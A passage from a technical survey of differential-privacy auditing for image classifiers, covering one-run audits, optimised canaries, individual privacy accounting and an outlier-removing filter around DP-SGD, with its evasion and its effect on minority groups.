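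In 2024, Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri changed both the game and the statistics in *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run*. As Boglioni and colleagues describe the method, the auditor pairs the canaries, and a coin flip decides which member of each pair joins the training set. The auditor then guesses which member was included, starting with the pairs whose scores differ most.

To convert the guesses into a value of epsilon, the auditor lists candidate values and assigns a full trade-off curve to each. For every curve, an algorithm calculates an upper limit on the probability of that many correct guesses. The auditor reports the largest epsilon whose curve makes the observed count too unlikely. A full curve restricts the training algorithm at every error rate, so it leaves much less room for the clustered failures that a single (ε, δ) pair allows. However, the reported epsilon depends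 on the family of curves the auditor chose.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores directly instead of converting them into guesses, which record whether a score was high or low but not by how much. It uses gradient canaries and every-step access. Each canary's score is the sum of its readings over all T steps, divided by √T. In units of C, the score has mean 0 and variance σ² if the canary was absent, and mean q√T and variance σ² + q(1 − q) if it was present. Both distributions are close to Gaussian when there are many steps.

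The auditor estimates the two means and two variances from the scores and builds a confidence region for all four. The audited epsilon is the smallest one that any pair of Gaussians in that region would produce.

In the earlier example run, with 2,500 steps, q = 0.082 and σ = 3, the two distributions are 1.37 standard deviations apart and the epsilon is about 6.3. With 2,500 canaries included in training and 2,500 left out, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 0.03 standard deviations. An auditor who knew the variances would certify a gap of about 1.32 standard deviations and an epsilon of about 6.

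On CIFAR-10 at a proven epsilon of 8, Agrawal and colleagues report lower bounds of about 6.7 for their Gaussian audit, 4.7 for the method with full trade-off curves and 3.3 for the original one. If a trainer claimed an epsilon of 5 for a run whose true value was 8, only the Gaussian audit would reveal the error.

The method requires the canary's clipped gradient to always have length C and the other images to contribute nothing along its direction. A gradient canary with a single nonzero coordinate meets the first condition by construction, and Agrawal and colleagues found that it came close enough to meeting the second in practice. An image canary meets neither reliably, so auditors who can only insert images and see the final model don't get these gains.

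### Better scores with final-model access

LiRA's shadow models would let an auditor limited to images correct for how easy each image is to classify, but training them would defeat the purpose of a one-run audit. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, instead train one additional network on held-out images. For each image, this network predicts the mean and standard deviation of the score that the audited model would give it if it had not been in training. A canary then gets a high membership score if the audited model is much more confident about it than predicted.

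Liu and colleagues tested a Wide ResNet trained on 45,000 ordinary images and half of 5,000 canaries. The new scores raised the average audited epsilon from 0.159 to 0.210 with the original one-run procedure, but lowered it from 0.147 to 0.134 with the trade-off curve method. The improvement was often larger on smaller training sets. With 20,000 training images, all of them canaries, the better of the two procedures gave 0.098 with the old scores and 0.268 with the new ones. They don't state the proven epsilon of these runs, so the comparison between old and new scores is more informative than the epsilon values themselves.

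Values this small call for caution, because the auditors tried every number of guesses in steps of ten and kept the highest bound for each run. Boglioni and colleagues did the same, and their MNIST results suggest how much this can raise the bound. When they audited random images with the original procedure, the bound was 0.212 at a proven epsilon of 8 and 0.217 at a proven epsilon of 1. The greater noise at epsilon 1 should reduce real leakage, so most of the 0.2 probably reflects chance and the practice of keeping the highest bound.

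### Canaries optimised through the training process

Boglioni and colleagues kept the audit as it was and improved the images. A good canary for a one-run audit has a low loss if the model trained on it and a high loss if it did not. They therefore minimise

φ = (total loss on the canaries that took part) − (total loss on the canaries left out).

The method uses a metagradient, which measures how a small change to a pixel before training would change the finished model's value of φ. Computing it requires differentiating back through the entire training run. In each of 500 rounds, the method splits the 1,000 canaries at random into two halves, trains a small network from new starting parameters on CIFAR-10 plus one half, without differential privacy, and then adjusts the pixels of all the canaries. The random splits matter because if the network can learn a canary from the others, that canary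 would have a low loss even when left out, which raises φ.

Optimising the canaries takes 96 to 120 hours on one GPU. They can then be reused for other networks and privacy levels. They look like random shapes and patterns to humans.

The table shows average results for a Wide ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and audited with final-model access and the trade-off curve method. Gradient Max, which a reviewer of the paper suggested, changes the pixels of held-out images to maximize their gradient norms.

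| Canaries | Proven ε = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.077 | 0.405 |
| Mislabelled images | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.225 |
| ClipBKD | 0.165 | 0.112 | 0.193 | 0.270 |
| Gradient Max | 0.263 | 0.070 | 0.272 | 0.970 |
| Metagradient | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.229 | 0.732 |

At a proven epsilon of 8, optimised images clearly did better than ordinary ones, and the simpler Gradient Max did at least as well as metagradients. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, metagradient canaries generally did better than Gradient Max. At a proven epsilon of 1 or 2, the order of the methods means little, because each value is an average of five runs and Gradient Max gave a higher value at epsilon 1 than at epsilon 2.

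Mislabelled images often work better than correctly labelled ones in multi-run audits, but here they did worse than random images. ClipBKD was designed to produce one image, so Boglioni and colleagues had to adapt it to produce 1,000.

Pre-training raised the audited epsilon, as it did in the multi-run audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro. When training started from a network pre-trained on public images, with a proven epsilon of 8, the audited epsilon was 1.207 with metagradient canaries, 1.793 with Gradient Max and 0.687 with random images.

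### Canaries that interfere less

The metagradient objective discourages interference only indirectly. Dagréou and colleagues target it explicitly with a method called IBIS, which works in two stages.

The selection stage uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how removing one training image would change the model's score on another. An image's influence on its own score measures how detectable it is, and its influence on another canary's score measures interference. IBIS takes the 10,000 training images with the most influence on their own scores. It then selects 1,000 of these one at a time, each time adding the image whose influence on its own score is largest compared with the strongest influence on that score from any canary already chosen.

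The refinement stage changes the pixels of these images and keeps their labels. It compares a model trained without any canaries (θ) with one trained on all of them (θ_C), and minimises

Σ_z [loss(θ_C, z) − loss(θ, z)] + λ · Σ_{x ≠ x′} ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩²,

where h(x) is the network's internal representation of image x. The loss terms reward canaries that the model learns only by training on them. The penalty, weighted by λ, pushes the representations of different canaries towards right angles. In linear regression, the effect of one canary on the loss of another is exactly zero when the two are at right angles in a suitable sense. The last layer of a classifier is also linear in the representations, so Dagréou and colleagues use the same condition there as an approximation.

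Low interference also makes the method fast. If the other canaries don't matter, IBIS can update one model as the images change instead of training on many random subsets. It took 1.2 hours on CIFAR-10.

The tests of the penalty used networks trained without differential privacy but with data augmentation and averaged weights. With the penalty, the effect of including a canary varied about a tenth as much with the choice of other canaries, and the attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5% rose from 11% to 31%. Metagradient canaries reached 15%, mislabelled images 22% and random images 5%, the same as chance. On CIFAR-100, IBIS was only slightly ahead of mislabelled images, with 35% against 33%.

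Without data augmentation or averaged weights, the attack detected all the IBIS canaries and all the mislabelled images, but only 6% of the random ones. One-run audits can therefore detect every canary used to train a non-private network, provided the canaries aren't average-case points.

### The same canaries under DP-SGD

The differences shrink when the trainer adds noise. Dagréou and colleagues audited a Wide ResNet trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, using final-model access, 1,000 canaries and a Gaussian version of the trade-off curve method. The table gives the average audited epsilon and the standard deviation over 15 runs:

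| Proven epsilon | Random | Mislabelled | Metagradient | IBIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 ± 0.14 | 0.09 ± 0.11 | 0.12 ± 0.13 | 0.13 ± 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.15 ± 0.17 | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.31 | 0.18 ± 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 ± 0.32 | 0.16 ± 0.16 | 0.38 ± 0.32 | 0.21 ± 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 ± 0.20 | 0.45 ± 0.43 | 0.86 ± 0.30 | 0.98 ± 0.38 |

The optimised canaries are clearly better than the others only at a proven epsilon of 10. IBIS and metagradient canaries perform too similarly to separate at any proven epsilon, so the advantage of IBIS under DP-SGD is that it needs less computation. At a proven epsilon of 1, every method gives a value near zero, with a standard deviation of about the same size or larger.

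An auditor usually runs a one-run audit once, so the spread of results matters as much as their average. A single audit with mislabelled images at a proven epsilon of 10 could easily give 0 or 0.9. Averages for random images also differ between the two teams. Boglioni and colleagues found 0.405 at a proven epsilon of 8, while Dagréou and colleagues found 0.21 at 10 with the same type of network.

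The measured epsilon values are below 1 because images leave a much weaker trace in the final model than the proof allows for, not because of the number of canaries. If each of 1,000 canaries leaked as much as a proven epsilon of 10 allows and didn't interfere with the others, an auditor who guessed only on the 200 most extreme scores would be right about 99% of the time. Even the original one-run procedure would typically certify an epsilon a little over 3.

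Audits can also combine many canaries with several training runs. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) draws canaries at random and uses each trained model to test several of them. Steinke and colleagues describe this method as rigorous and much more efficient than testing a single pair of datasets, though it needs more than one run.

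## Whether ordinary images are safer or only harder to attack

Audits of the final model repeatedly give an epsilon far below the proven one. At a proven epsilon of 10, even optimised canaries gave less than 1, and random images gave about 0.2. These results do not establish that the models leak that little, but Modi and colleagues explain why it would matter if they did. In the CIFAR-10 results they cite, private training reached about 60% accuracy at a proven epsilon of 1 and needed an epsilon of about 8 to pass 80%, while ordinary training exceeds 99%. If the true epsilon of the more accurate private models were close to 1, trainers could have both useful models and strong privacy.

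### The argument from low audits

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The attack in the audit is close to the best one possible.
2. The audited image is like the images whose privacy matters.
3. The auditor has about the same access as a real attacker.
4. Therefore the model leaks much less than the proven epsilon allows.

Even if the premises hold, they support only the conclusion that images like the audited one leak little to attackers like the simulated one. The true epsilon is a maximum over all datasets, examples and tests, so it could still equal the proven value.

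Past audits give little reason to assume that an attack is close to the best possible. Using the same blank image on CIFAR-10, Annamalai and De Cristofaro got an audited epsilon about seven times as high when they started from a pre-trained network. LiRA, the standard attack since 2021, uses a likelihood-ratio test, which is the best possible test of a score whose two distributions are known. But LiRA has to estimate those distributions, and its score is only the model's confidence on the target image. A better attack could use other information from the model.

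Small samples add to the problem. If an attack has a true epsilon of 1.4 and a Gaussian trade-off curve, an audit with 200 models per side and a threshold halfway between the bell curves would return an epsilon of zero about half the time.

The second premise fails if the concern is the most exposed person. Without differential privacy, Aerni and colleagues found the most exposed CIFAR-10 image far easier to detect than the average one. Defenders of the premise can reply that DP-SGD narrows this difference, and that many audits already use images more conspicuous than any real photograph. If a blank or mislabelled canary gives a low value, an ordinary image should give a lower one. That inference holds only if the canary is easier to detect than ordinary images under every attack, including untried ones. Which images are easier to detect can also depend on the training method, as the canaries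 for SELENA showed.

Many trainers publish only a finished model, and final-model audits describe that situation fairly well. These audits also give the attacker advantages a real one may lack, such as knowledge of the other training images. But a public starting model or federated training can make a real attacker stronger than the audit assumes. The attacker may also want to learn something other than membership, such as the label of a known participant, which Pradhan and colleagues audited separately.

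More audits can't establish the first premise, because each one gives only a lower bound on privacy loss. An upper bound for a particular image would cover every attack, so the premise would be unnecessary.

### Upper bounds for one image

The standard accounting assumes that every image has a gradient of the full clipping length C at every step. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the gradient lengths each image actually had during one training run. Once the sequence of models is fixed, an image's gradient at each step is a known vector, so the leakage at that step depends only on the gradient's length, the noise and the sampling rate.

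They measure it with the Rényi divergence, a distance between two distributions that adds up over steps. It has an order α that sets how much weight rare outcomes get. If an image's total at order α is o, its individual epsilon is

ε = o + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1).

An exact calculation needs every image's gradient at every step. For 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, it also needs about 10 million numerical computations, which take more than seven hours. Yu and colleagues therefore measured gradient lengths only occasionally and rounded them to hundredths of C. That left about 100 computations, which took less than three seconds. For 1,000 randomly chosen images, the estimates correlated with the exact values at more than 0.99.

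The table shows the spread of individual epsilons. The largest on CIFAR-10 was 7.8. A larger clipping length C would widen the spread.

| | Lowest 10% below | Lowest 30% below | Median | Highest 30% above | Highest 10% above | Share at the worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.68 | about 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.71 | 4.89 | 6.73 | 7.69 | 7.82 | about 35% |

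On MNIST, this is good evidence that ordinary images are safer, not just harder to attack. If the leakage follows a Gaussian curve, even the best attacker, with access to every training step, would correctly guess whether the median digit was in the training data about 52% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 76% for the median photograph. Its individual epsilon of 6.73 corresponds to a typical gradient length of about 0.9C over the run, so short gradients give it little protection. Boglioni and colleagues measured an epsilon of 0.405 for random CIFAR-10 images at a proven epsilon of 8, and the individual bound explains almost none of that gap. Much of it may come from hiding the intermediate models and from interference by the other images, which the individual bound does not include, but weak attacks would produce the same gap.

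Images with a higher final training loss had higher individual epsilons, and the correlation between epsilon and the logarithm of the loss was above 0.9. The groups that a model classifies worst therefore tend to get the weakest privacy. On CIFAR-10, the average epsilon of cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44.2% higher than that of cars, the class with the highest accuracy. On a gender-classification task with face photographs, the average epsilon of the racial group with the lowest accuracy was 35.1% higher than that of the group with the highest. Yu and colleagues warn that giving groups with low accuracy more weight in training, a common way to improve their accuracy, would widen the privacy gap.

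Yu and colleagues call their guarantee output-specific because it applies only to outcomes that share the observed sequence of models. Taken literally, the definition is very weak, because the noise gives any exact sequence of models a probability far below δ. The individual epsilon is better understood as the total privacy loss of one image over one training run than as a guarantee that a trainer could give in advance.

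### When similar images hide one another

*Gradients Look Alike* (2023) gives privacy bounds for one image in one fixed dataset, and these bounds don't depend on a single observed run. The title refers to the idea that an image is hard to notice if the rest of the data would have produced similar updates without it. Whether this similarity helps protect the image depends on how the trainer averages the gradients.

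Suppose a batch holds B images with average gradient ḡ, and the trainer divides the sum of gradients by the actual number of images. Adding an image with gradient g changes the average by

(g − ḡ) / (B + 1).

If DP-SGD divides by the actual batch size, a dog photograph whose gradient is close to the average barely changes the update, even if that gradient is long. Standard DP-SGD instead divides by the expected batch size, which is fixed, so adding the image shifts the sum by its whole gradient, whatever the other gradients are. For standard DP-SGD, the better bounds in *Gradients Look Alike* therefore come from the image's own short gradient, as they do for Yu and colleagues. Similar images can still help indirectly, because the network learns the class from them, which shrinks the gradients of typical members.

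Adding up the leakage across steps is harder than in the standard proof, since an image's later gradients depend on the noise in earlier steps. The paper's composition theorem uses the expected leakage of each step over many possible training runs. For MNIST, the paper estimates this leakage by training with and without each of 10 images. Its single-step bounds for 500 CIFAR-10 images show a long tail of better-protected images. Correctly classified images had better bounds on average than misclassified ones throughout training. The paper does not state what share of images is protected, so the 35% and 3% from Yu and colleagues remain the most concrete figures.

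Other work uses individual accounting to change the training itself. Feldman and Zrnic proposed in 2021 that a trainer should keep using each example until its own accumulated loss reaches a fixed budget, so that examples with small gradients can be used for longer. The formal guarantee is the same for everyone. *Individualized PATE* (2022) and *Have it your way* (2023) instead have the trainer set a separate budget for each person before training, based on that person's privacy preferences. The first applies this to PATE, a method that trains an ensemble of models and learns from their noisy votes, and the second to DP-SGD. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, measure each person's privacy loss from a training run.

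A trainer can't publish individual epsilons freely, because they depend on the private data. A value of 7.8 for someone's photograph would reveal that the network found it difficult, and so that it was probably unusual. Yu and colleagues suggest two safe uses:

- **Telling each person their own value.** This reveals nothing more about anyone else, because the calculation uses only that person's image and the models, which the guarantee already treats as public.
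- **Publishing noisy statistics of the whole group.** At an extra epsilon of 0.1, the averages and quantiles they released were off by about 1%. The median on MNIST came out as 0.436 instead of 0.431.

A low median doesn't justify adding less noise, because the images at the worst-case value would lose protection. The bounds also apply to one dataset, and deleting some images can make the remaining ones easier to detect, as the privacy onion effect shows. Yu and colleagues note that groups with weak privacy may ask for deletion more often, which would weaken protection for those who stay.

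### Removing the outliers during training

Modi and colleagues tried to lower the audited epsilon directly while keeping the proven one. Their method, a filter around DP-SGD, works like this:

1. The trainer runs DP-SGD as usual and gives every image in a batch a score. In the main experiments, the score is the largest single coordinate of the image's gradient.
2. After each epoch, the trainer finds the five highest-scoring images in each class.
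3. From then on, those images contribute a gradient of zero.

Over 100 epochs this drops 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 8.3% of the MNIST ones.

Filtering usually complicates a privacy proof, because one added image could change which others are dropped. Modi and colleagues avoid this by requiring each image's score to depend only on that image and the current private model. Earlier filters against poisoned data used statistics of the whole dataset, such as the covariance of the gradients, so a single image could change every image's score.

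Suppose the images in one dataset have scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the neighbouring dataset also contains a canary with a score of 8. If the filter drops the two highest-scoring images from each, 5 and 3 remain in the first dataset and 7, 5 and 3 remain in the second, so the datasets still differ in one image. In general, if the two datasets share s images and the filter drops k from each, at least s − k shared images remain in both, so the number of differences cannot grow.

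The standard proof for combining steps treats the models produced so far as fixed and requires only that the two datasets are neighbours at the next step. The filter keeps them neighbours, so the proven epsilon stays the same. The proof also requires that the order of the data doesn't matter, so it doesn't cover DP-FTRL, a private optimiser for which it does. The guarantee covers the published models but not the list of dropped images, which the trainer would have to keep secret.

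The table shows audited values for the small convolutional network at a proven epsilon of 10, with both statistical shortcuts. Where there were two blank-image experiments, it gives both.

| Canary | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClipBKD | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
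| Blank | 0.46 | 0 | 3.71 and 2.45 | 0 and 0.59 |

Test accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.6% to 97.9% on MNIST, where the number of test errors rose by more than half. The largest drop, 4.6 points, was on the Purchase records at the same proven epsilon.

Modi and colleagues used the shortcuts for both versions partly because inflated values make the filter look as bad as possible. With valid thresholds and direct conversion, the certified epsilon is often already zero without the filter, as it is for the mislabelled CIFAR-10 image, so the filter cannot lower it. The MNIST audit with 1,000 models is better evidence, because valid direct conversion gave between 0.13 and 1.16 without the filter and zero with it.

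The choice of score also matters more than the paper suggests. It compares ten scores on CIFAR-10 and concludes that the filter works consistently, but six of them left an audited epsilon above 1.1. Both versions of the largest-coordinate score gave zero, while ranking by the gradient's Euclidean length gave 1.37 with clipped gradients and 1.19 with unclipped ones. Filtering the blank image every 5, 10 or 20 epochs gave values from 1.19 to 1.39, higher than the 0.46 measured without a filter, so random variation between experiments must be large.

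### Less leakage or a removable test point

Modi and colleagues offer two explanations for the values near zero. The filtered algorithm may have a smaller true epsilon, or current image audits may miss some leakage.

The leakage from the canaries themselves probably did fall. In one experiment, the filter removed a mislabelled digit that was not designed to evade it after about six of the 100 epochs. If an image with full-length gradients contributes to only 6% of the steps, its μ falls from 2 to 2·√0.06 = 0.49 and its epsilon falls from 10 to about 1.9, even against an attacker who sees every step.

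That calculation counts only the canary's own gradients. In the example with scores, the image with a score of 7 was kept only because the canary was present, so an attacker could look for that image instead of the canary. In a related experiment, Modi and colleagues trained 500 MNIST models with a blank canary and 500 without it, and recorded the loss on every ordinary training image. Even the most revealing ordinary image gave a much lower audited value than the canary had given without the filter, and with a held-out threshold it gave zero.

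They present this as evidence that the filter doesn't expose anyone else, in response to the privacy onion effect. But as they describe the experiment, the two groups of models differ only in the canary, so it tests whether the other images reveal the canary's presence. To find out whether the filter makes those other images easier to detect, an auditor would have to train models with and without each of them.

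The low values also provide little information about leakage from the images that stay in training. Canaries are useful to auditors because they are outliers, but the filter removes outliers. An audit whose canary is dropped after six epochs doesn't measure the leakage of a photograph used in all 100. The second premise of the argument from low audits is therefore harder to defend for a filtered model than for an unfiltered one.

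### Canaries built to survive the filter

An auditor who knows about the filter would look for a canary that stays below its threshold. Modi and colleagues searched for one by starting from a mislabelled digit and simulating training three times in each of 50 rounds. If the filter dropped the image, they changed its pixels, using a penalty with weight λ to bring the gradient below the threshold.

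With no penalty, the image lasted about six epochs. The best setting extended this to 16.7 on average, but no setting got an image through all 100 epochs. In a full audit with the filter, the optimised image gave zero, while the unoptimised one had given 0.65. To evade the filter, an image needs a modest gradient, which leaves a weaker trace, so the two aims partly conflict. The search was small, though, and its objective didn't match what the audit measures.

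The filter weakened the audit less when there were many canaries. It removed about three-quarters of 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, but the audited epsilon for the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67. The group's values changed little with valid thresholds and direct conversion.

Modi and colleagues also tested the filter without differential privacy, using the label-only attack that Aerni and colleagues had designed against HAMP. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries under HAMP and 0.95% under the filter. The filter therefore does more than hide the model's confidence, but this result doesn't show how the filter would do against an attack designed for it.

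Gradient canaries got past the filter. In one attack, the auditor recorded the sixth-highest score in a class at every epoch of a separate training run, then inserted 500 copies of a one-coordinate gradient set to the lowest of these values. The filter drops five examples per class, so it never removed them. The audited epsilon for the group was 27.26 with and without the filter. That is about the highest value the Gaussian formulas can return from 200 models per side, so the attack made essentially no mistakes.

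In another attack, the auditor exploited the filter by inserting 500 canaries with a gradient of 1 in one coordinate and 600 with a gradient of −5/6 in the same coordinate. These gradients sum to zero, so without the filter the two groups largely mask each other. The filter dropped the 500 larger gradients, so they no longer masked the 600 smaller ones, whose audited epsilon rose from 4.43 to 27.26.

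The proven epsilon of 10 applies to one example, not to hundreds, so neither result violates it. Both attacks assume that the auditor controls gradients and knows the filter's settings. When Modi and colleagues tried to reproduce the cancelling attack with actual inputs, they couldn't control the gradient lengths throughout training, and the filter consistently removed only about 1% of the canaries it was supposed to remove.

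A single gradient canary could probably evade the filter too. Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that a canary gradient spread evenly over all parameters worked almost as well as one in a single coordinate. In a network with a million parameters, such a gradient has length C, but its largest coordinate is only C/1,000. A filter that ranks images by their largest coordinate would leave it in. Modi and colleagues used one-coordinate gradients, so they didn't test this case. Ranking by gradient length might catch it, but did worse against the image canaries.

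### Who the filter removes

The filter drops real images that are outliers along with the canaries. Modi and colleagues counted these outliers among the coloured even and odd digits described earlier, varying the share of digits in the majority colour.

| Share of each class in the majority colour | Minority images removed (even, odd) | Majority images removed (even, odd) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 100%, 100% | 1.2%, 1.1% |
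| 95% | 27.6%, 21.4% | 0.3%, 0.6% |
| 90% | 12.2%, 8.6% | 0.5%, 0.8% |
| 75% | 4.3%, 3.2% | 0.8%, 1.1% |

The filter removes about 500 images per class over the run. When the minority makes up 0.5% of a class, or about 150 images, the filter removes all of them. At 5%, minority images make up about 83% of the removed even digits, and at 25%, about 64%.

The model also became less accurate on the minority groups. Modi and colleagues regard this as partly unavoidable, because any method with a low audited epsilon has to stop the model from memorising unusual examples. Yu and colleagues had found that groups with low accuracy also have weak privacy. The filter would improve privacy for such a group by excluding many of its members from training, but this makes the model less likely to learn to classify the group well. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application. If a medical classifier's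 training data excluded every patient with a rare condition, those patients' records would be protected, but the classifier would fail to diagnose the condition in new patients.

### Which point answers which question

Auditors have used the same number, the audited epsilon, for four different purposes. Each needs its own kind of point.

| Purpose | Point to audit | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|
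| Checking the code | Gradient canary that the trainer's own code samples into batches | Every step |
| Testing the proof | Gradient canary, together with the worst dataset the auditor can construct | Whatever the proof assumes |
| Estimating the risk to the most exposed person | The most exposed real images, or canaries at least as exposed | What a real attacker would have |
| Describing typical risk | Random images from the training distribution | What a real attacker would have |

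In the first two cases, an unrealistic point is an advantage. If a gradient canary gives a low value, the audit is usually weak, since the proof predicts strong detection. With shuffled batches, a single gradient canary isn't enough, and the other examples in the dataset must also be worst-case.

The risk to the most exposed person is the hardest of the four estimates, because no rule identifies that person in advance. An auditor can try several kinds of canary, starting from the same initial model the trainer used, and should check that the training method doesn't remove them. Individual accounting also gives an upper bound on each image's privacy loss. For roughly 35% of CIFAR-10 images, that bound is no lower than the proven worst-case epsilon, so a low audit result is the only evidence that they are safer.

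An average over random images is the right measure of typical risk, as long as the auditor presents it as an average. The median individual epsilon also helps, because it limits what better attacks could find. It is low enough on MNIST to support a claim that the typical digit is safe, but it is too high on CIFAR-10 to support the same claim about the typical image.
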